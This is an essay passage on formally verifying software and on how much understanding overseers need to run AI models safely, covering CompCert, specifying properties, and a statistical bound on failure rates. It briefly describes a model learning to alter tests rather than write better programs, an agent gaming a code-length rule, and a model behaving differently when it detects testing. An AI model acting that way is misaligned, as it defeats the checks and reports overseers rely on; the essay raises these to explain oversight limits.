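People could let Lean check the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof because about twenty lines stated what the proof had to show. Some software allows a similar approach. A compiler should translate the code people write into instructions for a computer without changing what the program does. Researchers proved that much of a compiler called CompCert does this. In 2011 another team tested 11 compilers with randomly generated programs and reported hundreds of bugs. The team found errors in the middle stages of all the other compilers, but none in the proven parts of CompCert.

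Such proofs used to take years of specialist work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, language models are now making it feasible to formally verify software at a much larger scale. This could greatly reduce the amount of code engineers have to read. If a computer has proved that a program never sends data outside the company, an engineer doesn't need to inspect every line for a leak.

Somebody still has to state the right property, even for a simple program. Suppose an engineer asks for code that sorts a list and requires only that the result be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. If the engineer also requires the result to contain the same items as the original, a proof settles whether the program sorts.

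"Well designed" is much harder to define. It means roughly that other people can understand the code and change it later without breaking it. An engineer could require every function to be shorter than 50 lines, but an agent could satisfy this rule by splitting a long function into meaningless pieces. Each new rule excludes some bad designs and probably some good ones too.

The same is true of "safe". If code rewards a model for every test its programs pass, a proof could establish that the code counts the passed tests correctly. It couldn't establish that a model trained this way will be honest, because nobody has a formal definition of honesty that covers everything the model might do. The model might learn to change the tests instead of writing better programs. People have to anticipate this before they can write a rule against it, which requires some understanding of how models learn.

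### How much understanding is enough

People have often run machines safely without fully understanding them. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines more than a century before physicists worked out the theory of heat. Boilers exploded, sometimes killing many people, but engineers added safety valves, tested boilers above their normal pressure and inspected them regularly. No one person understands every part of an airliner, yet flying is very safe. On this view, overseers need enough understanding to recognise dangerous conditions and respond in time. An AI company could likewise limit what a model can access, record its actions and stop using it when a monitor raises an alarm.

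This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete explanation of a model before using it, but a less convincing defence of using the most powerful models now. A boiler behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Claude's test results, however, may not carry over to normal use if it can often detect that it is being tested.

Aircraft engineers can also learn from millions of flights with the same design. Suppose a company runs a new model $n$ times without a serious failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls below 5% once $p$ is larger than about $3/n$, so the company can be fairly confident that the failure rate is no higher than $3/n$. After 30,000 runs without a serious failure, this limit is one in 10,000. If customers then use the model a million times a day, there could still be 100 serious failures daily.

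More runs would lower the limit, but a new model may arrive within months, and the old results are weaker evidence about it. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. To know whether that is true, an overseer needs some evidence of why the model passed the tests.
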